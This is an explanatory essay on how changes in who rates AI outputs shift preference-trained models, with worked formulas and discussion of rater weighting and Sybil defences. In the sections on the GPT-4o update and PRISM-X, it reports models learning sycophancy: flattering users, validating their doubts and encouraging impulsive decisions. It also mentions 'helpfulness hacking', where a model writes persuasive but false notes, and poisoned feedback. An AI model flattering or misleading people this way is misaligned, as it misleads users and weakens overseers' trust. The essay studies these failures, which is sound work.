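When leaderboard-style votes are used to train a model, a change in the voters can alter how the model behaves, whereas on a leaderboard it changes only the ranking.

Training on preferences runs in a loop. Raters' choices train the reward model, whose scores guide the language model's training. The developer releases the trained model, users react to it, and some of their reactions become data for the next round.

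Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that developers usually combine raters' data anonymously before training the reward model, so the training data shows which answer was chosen but not who chose it. Training therefore treats a vote from someone who joined yesterday the same as one from someone with two years' experience.

### How votes become a score

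The reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. For each recorded choice, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected answer),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts a gap between scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses, on a different scale. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.

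Raters rarely all agree. If a share *p* of them prefer a candid answer to a flattering one, the average loss is lowest when

reward gap = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 60% of the old pool prefers the candid answer, but only 30% of newcomers do. The candid answer starts with a log-odds lead of 0.41. The flip threshold for majority votes is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.3) = 1/3, so the candid answer loses its lead once newcomers cast more than a third of the votes, even if everyone votes honestly and the old pool's preferences stay the same.

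### Why a small change in votes can cause a large change in behaviour

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. A setting called β controls this limit, and a lower β allows more movement. In the ideal case where training reaches its optimum,

new odds of the candid answer = old odds × e^(reward gap/β).

The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

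Suppose the model can give only these two answers, starts out giving each half the time, and has a β of 0.1.

| Newcomers' share of votes | Raters who prefer the candid answer | Reward gap | How often the trained model is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

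When newcomers' share of the rater pool rises from 20% to 40%, the pooled preference for candor falls by only 6 percentage points, but the model's share of candid answers falls from 83% to 31%. The low β amplifies the change. With a β of 1, the model would give candid answers exactly as often as raters preferred them.

Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and developers combine several reward signals, so one change in the pool would normally have a smaller effect than the table shows. But a reward model applies what it has learned to requests that no rater saw. If newcomers reject candid comments on cover letters, the reward model may also give lower scores to candid comments on business plans.

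A routine accuracy check could miss the reversal, because each reward model is tested on votes from its own rater pool. When 54% of raters prefer the candid answer, a model that scores that answer higher agrees with 54% of votes. If that share falls to 48%, a model that scores the flattering answer higher agrees with 52% of votes, so the two models look about equally accurate.

### Disagreements hidden from the reward model

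The one-third threshold applies when there are only two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough votes on randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks answers by a form of Borda count, in which an answer's position depends on the average share of comparisons it wins against all the alternatives. Newcomers can therefore reverse the order of two answers even if they agree with the old pool about which of the two is better.

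Suppose the model could also refuse to answer, and newcomers cast half the votes.

| Share of votes | Old pool | Newcomers | Combined pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid over flattering | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Candid over refusal | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Flattering over refusal | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Candid answer's average | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Flattering answer's average | 62.5% | 65% | 63.75% |

Both groups prefer the candid answer to the flattering one by 60% to 40%, but the flattering answer gets the higher reward in the combined pool. This is because the newcomers who dislike candour would rather have no answer at all than a candid one.

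Votes also don't record how much each choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. If leaving out the grant benefits 80% of students by 1 point each and harms the other 20% by 10 points each, students lose 1.2 points on average, but they vote four to one to leave it out. An influx of low-income students could correct this.

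Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. Standard preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Careless newcomers may roughly meet that condition, but newcomers who judge by a different standard generally do not.

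Distributional preference learning, a partial remedy, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people's judgments of the answer depend on something missing from the data, such as who the raters were.

The team tested this on a dataset in which raters looked for the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models had no information about which instruction applied. One measure of hidden disagreement is the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

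The mixture also caused a practical problem. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that rated each answer by the low end of its range of possible scores did so 13% of the time. The distributional model recognised helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

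An operator could track the same measure during an influx. A sudden fall would suggest that the newcomers judge differently, though careless votes could also lower it. Judging answers by the bottom of their range could let a small hostile group pull down an answer that most people like.

### How much preferences differ between people

The worked examples assume large differences between old and new raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people really differ. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. An anonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's background and stated preferences, so researchers can recalculate the results for a different mix of people.

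The ranking of the models depended on the mix of participants. Palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, while mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced very different results. The topic also mattered. One model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could discuss anything.

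Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everyone. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that suited the population poorly. In the American sample, panels made up only of men made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. An influx of new raters could likewise improve results on average but worsen them for a minority.

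No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the American sample's most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

A developer can also change whose judgments count by adding a source of feedback, even if no new people arrive. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

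The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Adding a signal has a similar effect to adding voters. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put it 0.6 points below. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.2 points. At 40% the two answers tie, and at any higher weight the flattering answer scores higher. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not disclose its weights.

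OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. A user trial is a weak check on training that relies on user feedback, because both favour whatever users like at first.

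OpenAI did not blame an influx of users, but it observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A later experiment suggests that a model can learn flattery from a stable, honest and diverse pool of raters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Llama model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and, in a blind test, compared these models with the original Llama and a version given a written description of the user.

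Both trained models were more popular than the original. AI graders also scored them as more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. Participants rated more sycophantic answers higher even after allowing for length, so a trial with the same people would have favoured the change. Better demographic balance would not necessarily prevent this, because many kinds of people reward flattery.

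Adapting the model to each participant raised the average rating by only about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with training on everyone's ratings together. Most of the benefit therefore came from preferences that participants shared. If newcomers share those preferences, an influx may reinforce the model's existing tendencies more than it changes their direction.

The returning participants' stated wishes were also stable. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This suggests changes in membership may affect a pool's stated wishes more than experience does. However, only about a third of the original participants took part, and it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words. Stable wishes also don't guarantee stable votes, since Arena's existing voters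 became stricter over time.

### Spam among paid contributors

Paid data work can also attract newcomers faster than a company can check them. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine into Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. According to internal documents, contributors flooded a programme meant for experts with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text between March 2023 and April 2024.

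A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required, and that 800 spammers once joined the manager's team at the same time. Many spammers reportedly still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story, saying it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents show a problem with the company's workforce, but not that spam changed any Google model.

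Random votes from careless raters partly cancel out, but if a developer trains a model to imitate written answers that include spam, the model may learn the spam's false statements.

Among its countermeasures, Scale AI reportedly used a tool to detect AI-written text and excluded contributors from certain countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Excluding a whole country also removes the judgments of its honest workers.

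Even when a company records each contributor's identity, the record may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts on AI-training platforms hire workers elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, and share the pay. A developer who weighted votes by the country on record would then treat these workers as American or European.

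### Hostile users and the attempt to filter them

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. It launched on a Wednesday, and by Friday Microsoft was apologising for Tay's offensive posts (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay became a standard example of users deliberately teaching a chatbot to behave badly.

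In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied how a model could learn from helpful users while ignoring "trolls". They trained a program to recognise unsafe messages from 200 labeled examples, about ten per simulated user. The messages were real, but the team invented the trolls' labels. Trolls made up half of the users in every test that included them.

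One filter removed individual labels that disagreed with a model trained on other parts of the data. Another also removed everyone whose labels disagreed too often. The table shows the final program's error rate on clean data, including the rate after perfect removal of the trolls' bad examples.

| Other half of the users | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by user and label | Perfect removal |
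|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also helpful | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering by user rather than by label helps because trolls tend to reoffend. Suppose a checking model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. Removing every label the model disagrees with would remove 20% of honest users' labels. Removing users with at least five disagreements in ten labels would catch 95% of trolls and only 3% of honest users. With just two labels from each user, requiring two disagreements would catch only 49% of trolls. Filtering by user is therefore less effective during an influx, when many users have provided only a few labels.

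Even when filtering works, it can remove many good examples. Against trolls who reversed most of their labels, only 54% of the examples the combined filter removed were bad. The filter made results worse against the trolls in the last row, because the checking model could not identify their subtle messages as unsafe. It could also classify honest newcomers with a different idea of safety as trolls, but Ju and colleagues did not test that case.

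Ju and colleagues also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot open to the public. Crowd workers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In a sample of 527 messages, considering a user's other messages again improved the detection of bad ones. The team warned that trolls may behave differently elsewhere, and did not study whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

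Research on poisoned feedback shows that a small share of deliberately false ratings can change a model's behaviour, sometimes without visibly affecting its average performance.

### Training note writers on community ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train AI note writers on the community's ratings while keeping some information about the raters. In this method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how raters with various viewpoints would judge a draft. The system would then estimate the draft's score under the bridging algorithm and use that score as the reward.

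The idea builds on *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which used AI to write notes that could win support from diverse raters. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note had won enough support to appear.

If the method works as intended, a wave of raters from one side should have little effect on the reward, because the algorithm discounts one-sided support. Newcomers from both sides who share a preference could affect it much more. If they all favoured confident wording, for example, the AI would learn to write confidently whether or not its notes were accurate. Li and colleagues use "helpfulness hacking" to describe the general danger that a model learns to write persuasive notes that may be false. They propose safeguards such as checking that each rating account belongs to a different person and limiting any one account's influence.

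The damage would be greater if bad raters took control of the consensus, as they did in Truong and colleagues' simulation. An AI trained on the results would then learn to write more unhelpful notes.

X already trains AI writers on its ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which uses a version of the language model Grok trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful while using 22% of all ratings. Miller, Baxter and their four colleagues all work for the company that runs the system.

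A change in raters would reach different parts of the Community Writer at different speeds:

- **Within minutes:** A deletion model checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. It can act after three ratings if it is very confident. If newcomers rate a note first, the system may delete it before established raters see it.
- **Within days:** Another component compares drafts with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. The writer produced roughly 130 successful notes a day in June, so its list of successes could turn over in less than a day.
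- **After retraining:** The customised Grok model keeps the tastes of earlier raters until the company trains it again.

X also limits how many notes an AI account can submit, based mainly on its results over 14 days. An account can submit 500 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 20% of its total, but 50 if the margin is 10%. If stricter new raters cut that margin from 20% to 10%, the account's output could fall by 90% even if its notes were as accurate as before.

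The deletion model receives ratings grouped by viewpoint, which gives it some protection against an influx of raters who share one viewpoint. But deleting a note stops other raters from correcting a mistaken first impression. Miller and colleagues did not test the system during an influx, and they paused updates to it during the four weeks they measured.

### Methods that resist false or noisy votes

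Raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. Under a Borda count, for example, a rater can help their favourite answer by ranking its closest rival below answers they like less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines training methods that remove this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. A weaker guarantee, ε-strategyproofness, limits the possible gain to a small amount, ε.

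In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with *k* raters produces a result *k* times worse than the best possible one, measured by the raters' total benefit. The paper therefore proposes a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes a median and chooses cautiously where the data are uncertain. This method is approximately strategyproof if the data cover the relevant answers well enough, and its result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and votes grow.

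This guarantee covers only a rater acting alone, not a coordinated group or one person with many accounts. It also applies only to raters who consistently answer as if they had different preferences, not to those who reverse selected votes afterwards. The method requires a record of who cast each vote, which the usual pipeline discards, and newcomers provide little data for estimating their preferences. The analysis also assumes that the raters represent the population the model will serve. If an influx makes the pool unrepresentative, even honest votes will produce the wrong result.

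Correcting for random mistakes is simpler if the operator knows how common they are. If a share *e* of votes is reversed at random,

true preference = (observed preference − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

With 10% of votes reversed, an observed preference of 58% implies a true preference of 60%. Correcting for the reversals increases the standard error by a quarter, so the operator needs about 56% more votes for the same precision.

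An influx can make the operator's assumed error rate wrong. If 20% of votes are now reversed but the operator still assumes 10%, a true preference of 60% appears as 56%, and the correction raises it to only 57.5%. The operator still identifies the right winner. But if the votes changed because honest newcomers disagree with earlier raters, treating their votes as mistakes would hide that disagreement.

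None of these studies follows a live training pipeline before, during and after an influx. A developer could do so by recording when each rater joined and training two reward models, one with the newcomers' votes and one without. In the first worked example, when newcomers cast 20% of the votes, the candid answer would lead by 0.41 in the model trained without their votes and by 0.16 in the model trained with them. The developer could therefore see the shift before the preference reversed.

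## How much weight a newcomer gets: admission, track records and trusted raters

An operator who notices that newcomers judge differently has to decide how much their judgments should count. Newcomers can outvote the established raters if they get full weight from the first day, but giving them no weight wastes what they know and lets the system become outdated as its old members leave. If 30% of raters leave each year and nobody replaces them, only about a third remain after three years.

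Most systems therefore let a newcomer's influence grow over time. How fast it can safely grow depends on how hard it is to get a new account and how quickly the operator can tell a good rater from a bad one.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

People with a bad reputation can shed it by opening a new account, so nobody can tell a true newcomer from a returning cheat. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how much this harms a community. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gets 2. Everyone can see each account's past choices. In every round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players joins.

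If players cannot change their names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community can remove this temptation by making newcomers pay dues, which here means that established players may cheat them for a round. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average score per round is

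1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players are new in each round and about 14% if a quarter are. The model assumes steady turnover, but the formula suggests that distrust of newcomers costs most when many people are joining.

New raters on Community Notes must rate ten notes before any of their ratings count. A site could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat would also keep out honest people with little money.

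Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The holder stays anonymous but cannot start again under another trusted name. Someone could still get extra certificates by using other people's identities, and the trade in Mechanical Turk accounts suggests that some people would sell theirs.

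### Why Sybil accounts are hard to exclude

A trusted authority is hard to do without. Douceur, writing about computer networks in 2002, considered two ways a system without one could check that two accounts have different owners. It can give every account a task that uses up scarce resources, such as a computing puzzle, or it can let accepted accounts vouch for new ones.

A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass a resource test for ten accounts. Unless the system tests all accounts at the same moment, the participant can reuse those resources and pass for any number. A public website can't test everyone at once because people join at different times. Vouching fails once the number of dishonest participants reaches the number of vouchers a new account needs, because they can then vouch for any number of invented accounts.

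Extra accounts reduce the number of people needed to change a result. In the earlier example of a vote split 700 to 300, forcing a tie would take 400 more opponents with one account each, but only 40 with ten accounts each.

Organisations other than governments can serve as the authority. Douceur pointed out that systems identifying computers by network address rely on the organisation that allocates the addresses. A site that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies, and its protection weakens if extra numbers become cheaper.

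### Weighting people by their accuracy

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. A common version starts with the majority answer to each item and scores everyone against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

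For yes-or-no questions with independent raters, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

weight = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

This gives a weight of 2.2 to someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 to someone who is right 60% of the time and zero to someone who guesses. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all give the opposite answer.

The formula needs a track record, which newcomers lack (the cold-start problem). If the operator assumes newcomers are guessing, even the best of them have no influence at first, but if it assumes they are average, an influx of careless people gets full weight.

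Gold questions, whose answers the operator already knows, can give a newcomer a track record, but a reliable one takes many questions. If the operator trusts anyone who gets at least four out of five right, about 92% of raters who are 90% accurate pass, but so do 34% of those who are 60% accurate. Requiring at least 16 out of 20 passes 96% of the better group and only 5% of the worse one. If 10,000 people arrive, however, 20 questions each means 200,000 answers that produce no new labels.

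Weights based on agreement can also greatly reduce an honest minority's influence. Suppose 60 established raters and 40 newcomers apply standards that give opposite answers on 30% of items, and everyone misapplies their own standard 5% of the time. Judged by the majority's standard, the established raters are right 95% of the time and the newcomers 68%. The newcomers' share of the total weight then falls from 40% to about 15%.

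If 60 newcomers instead join 40 established raters, the method treats the established raters as inaccurate. The simulation with misraters showed that Community Notes' rater filter has the same weakness.

Gold questions avoid this reversal, but the result depends on which questions are chosen. If they cover only items on which both standards agree, the newcomers score 95% and keep their full weight. If they include contested items, who looks accurate depends on the operator's own standard.

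### Space Warps and the television audience

The astronomy project Space Warps used gold questions on a large scale. Its volunteers look for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of 430,000 images over eight months. The researchers expected about one lens in every 5,000 images.

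The site mixed training images with the unknown ones. Some training images were real images with a simulated lens added, and others were real images in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers knew about the training images but could not tell which ones they were until after they answered, when the site showed them whether they had been right. Two in five images were for training at first, and this fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience.

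The software estimated how often each volunteer spotted a simulated lens and how often they correctly rejected an empty image. Both estimates started at 0.5, which gave a new volunteer no influence. Each answer then changed the odds that an image contained a lens:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if there is a lens) / (chance of this answer if there is none).

Each image started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens. It became a candidate above 0.95, and the site retired it below one in ten million. If volunteers correctly classify 90% of images with lenses and 90% of those without, each report of a lens multiplies the odds by nine, and six reports in a row make the image a candidate. If they are right 60% of the time, it takes 29 reports in a row. Volunteers who were always wrong would be as useful as those who were always right, because the software would learn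 to reverse their answers.

On the training images, this system found about 90% of the simulated lenses with few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed weight, it always found fewer than 80%, and fewer than 60% in a harder second round. The simulated lenses were fairly easy to see, so the system probably found a smaller share of real ones.

Newcomers still added noise. Only 774 of the 1,964 volunteers in the second round had taken part in the first. Marshall and colleagues inspected a sample of the simulated lenses that the system missed and attributed about 60% of the misses to random noise from inexperienced, low-skill volunteers. They suggested sending difficult images to more skilled people.

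However, excluding beginners altogether would have discarded much of the crowd's skill. In the first round, volunteers who had seen fewer than ten training images had, in total, about as much measured skill as everyone else combined. About 375 people, 1% of the crowd, made 90% of the total contribution, largely because they classified so many images. Many others were skilled enough to contribute as much but did not stay as long.

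The largest influx came with the second search. *The Red Radio Ring* (Geach, More and colleagues, 2015) reports that the BBC programme *Stargazing Live* launched it on 7 January 2014 to about 2 million viewers. A post by Zooniverse, which hosts the project, reports a million classifications in the first hour (*spacewarping live*, 2014). That is about 100 times the hourly rate in the first days of the earlier search.

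By the end of the third programme, two days later, volunteers had made over 7.5 million classifications, about 200 per image. They had found more than 50 possible lenses, according to Zooniverse's *Stargazing Live* (2014). Follow-up observations confirmed that the best candidate, a red ring, was a very bright galaxy magnified about ten times by a nearer one. Marshall and colleagues note that the volunteers had trained mainly on blue and green examples, so they could recognise lenses unlike those they had practised on.

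The accuracy figures come from the first search, not from the television week. Each image received 200 views that week, while the first search typically needed only about ten, so the number of volunteers may have mattered as much as the weighting. The task also suited newcomers, because each image either contains a lens or does not, and few viewers had a reason to lie.

Astronomers still use the approach. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging* (2020) describes a later Space Warps search in which a third of the first 15 images shown to each newcomer were for training. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2026) reports that volunteers searching images from the Euclid space telescope were typically less decisive than researchers when grading possible lenses.

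### Limiting the damage a new account can do

A recommendation site has no training images, but its operators later find out whether people liked what it recommended. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises a 2007 method that uses this information.

Suppose a site predicts how much Ana will like a film. Ben rates the film, which changes the prediction. When Ana later rates it herself, the site checks whether Ben's rating made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts Ben's record to match. The method, called the Influence Limiter, scales down Ben's next rating so that

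largest possible harm ≤ Ben's net benefit so far + *c*/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it will accept. Each new account can do at most *c*/*n* damage, so *n* of them can do at most *c* in total. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, each new account can add at most 0.001 units of error. An account must do an equal amount of good before it can do any more damage.

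Limiting newcomers' influence also loses information from the honest ones. Their early ratings have little influence and so earn little credit, which means their influence grows in proportion to its current size. Suppose each good rating raises a newcomer's limit by 10%. Growing from 0.001 to 1 then takes 73 ratings. To withstand a million fake accounts, the operator would start newcomers at one millionth, and reaching 1 would take 145 ratings. Protecting against a thousand times as many accounts therefore only doubles the wait. In general, the information lost per honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*).

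Resnick and Sami also proved that, in the worst case, no method with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order. An informed rater looks much like a random guesser until the system has seen many ratings. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, a fully protected system has to ignore everyone, so even this method depends on accounts taking money or effort to create.

The guarantee covers total damage across all items, not damage to any one item. A coordinated group could improve thousands of minor recommendations and then use the credit it earned to distort one important result. The method ignores how a false rating affects later predictions. It also needs a later verdict to check ratings against, which preference data for AI training often lack.

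Newcomers with unusual tastes can do well under this method because the site measures their usefulness separately for each person or group that receives recommendations. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a related guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Both approaches work best when different people can get different results. A public leaderboard gives everyone the same ranking, so the people who run it still have to choose between users' standards.

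### A few trusted ratings

Methods based on agreement can fail when unreliable raters outnumber reliable ones. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved that the operator can solve this problem by providing a limited number of ratings.

In the basic setting, an unknown share α of raters is reliable, and the rest may collude in any way. Each rater rates *k* randomly chosen items, and the operator rates *k*₀ items. The aim is to find the best share β of the items.

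The method looks for large groups of raters who seem to favour the same items. Two raters rarely judge the same item, so it infers from the overall pattern of ratings which items each person would rate highest. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they should form one large group. If they are 30% of the pool, the pool can contain at most three separate groups of that size, and the operator can use their own ratings to tell which one to trust.

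Ratings from trusted raters are essential when fewer than half of the raters in the crowd are reliable. A dishonest group can then be as large and consistent as the reliable one but favour different items, and no one can tell from the crowd's ratings alone which group is honest.

With at least 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is no more than ε below that of the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. This requires

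*k* of order 1/(βα³ε⁴) and *k*₀ of order log(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. If ten times as many people arrive but the reliable share stays the same, the operator has no extra work. If the influx halves the reliable share, each rater must judge eight times as many items, but the operator needs only slightly more ratings.

The formulas leave out constant factors, and the workloads they imply can be very large. Suppose the operator wants the best tenth of items, 30% of raters are reliable, ε is 0.1 and the missing constants equal 1. The operator must then rate about 5,800 items, and each rater about 3.7 million. The theorem is evidence that the approach can work in principle, but it isn't a practical plan, although Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' workload could probably be lower.

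The theorem also defines reliable raters as those who rank items roughly as the operator does, even if they are stricter or more lenient. This excludes honest newcomers with different priorities, so the method may discard their judgments along with the spam.

### Tournesol's limit on every voter

Tournesol is a public website where volunteers compare online videos to say which ones recommendation algorithms should promote. It limits how strongly each voter can affect a score. *Tournesol* (2021) calls this principle "one voter, one unit force", and it stops the most active contributors from dominating the scores.

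Under this principle, each voter pulls a video's score towards their own rating with the same force, however extreme the rating. An ordinary median works this way too, but it gives little protection when a video has few voters. If a video's only raters are five newcomers who all give it 10, its median is 10.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) introduces Mehestan, an algorithm for scoring many items when each has few votes. The algorithm limits how much any one voter can change a score. A simple way to create such a limit is to add a pull towards zero that strengthens as the score moves away. If each voter can move the score by at most 0.1, five newcomers can raise it from zero to only 0.5, and raising it to 10 takes at least 100 people.

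This protection also holds back an excellent video that only five honest people have seen. It limits the influence of each account, not each person, so 100 Sybil accounts have as much influence as 100 separate voters.

Low participation is another problem. *Solidago* (2022), which describes a scoring system for the platform, reports that most people are not very active on it. The paper suggests letting voters delegate their votes and having members and institutions vouch for people's expertise. Delegation would give inactive people a say but concentrate influence in the delegates they choose. Vouching by members would have the weakness that Douceur identified, unless an outside institution checked the first people to vouch.

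### Comparing the defences

Reweighting the pool to match a target population corrects its composition but doesn't prevent coordinated voting, and it can give a brigade more influence. Suppose 900 women and 100 men vote, and the operator wants each gender to count for half. If 50 of the men belong to a brigade, they are 5% of the voters but get 25% of the total weight.

| Method | Careless newcomers | Honest newcomers who judge differently | Coordinated newcomers |
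|---|---|---|---|
| Dues or a waiting period | Deters some | Delays them too | Makes new accounts costlier, but patient groups can wait |
| One certificate per person | Little effect | Lets them in | Blocks most Sybil accounts but not brigades of real people |
| Weights from gold questions | Works well after enough questions | Depends on which questions the operator chooses | Weak, because members can answer correctly |
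| Weights from agreement | Works well if most raters are careful | Can silence the smaller group | Fails if the group can change the consensus |
| Influence Limiter | Limits their harm | Works best if groups can get separate results | Limits total damage but not damage to one item |
| Trusted ratings | Strong in theory | May discard people who disagree with the operator | Strong in theory, even against a majority |
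| Equal force per voter | Limits each person's effect | Counts them like anyone else | Limits each account but not the number of accounts |
| Population weights | Little effect | Corrects the mix | No protection, and can strengthen a brigade |

Operators can combine these methods with defences against coordination, such as X's check against invited raters, tests for unusual voting records, or the Hugo Awards' rule that divides one point among a ballot's nominees. Population weights can multiply the votes of Sybil accounts and brigades, so operators should look for these before applying the weights.

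Population weights can also stop accuracy weights from silencing a minority. The operator would compare each rater only with others in the same group, then weight each group by its share of the target population. In the earlier example, the 40 newcomers would each score 95% by their own group's standard and keep 40% of the total weight if that was their share of the target population. The operator must define the groups by something other than how people vote, such as language or region, because otherwise a brigade could count as its own group and get the same protection.
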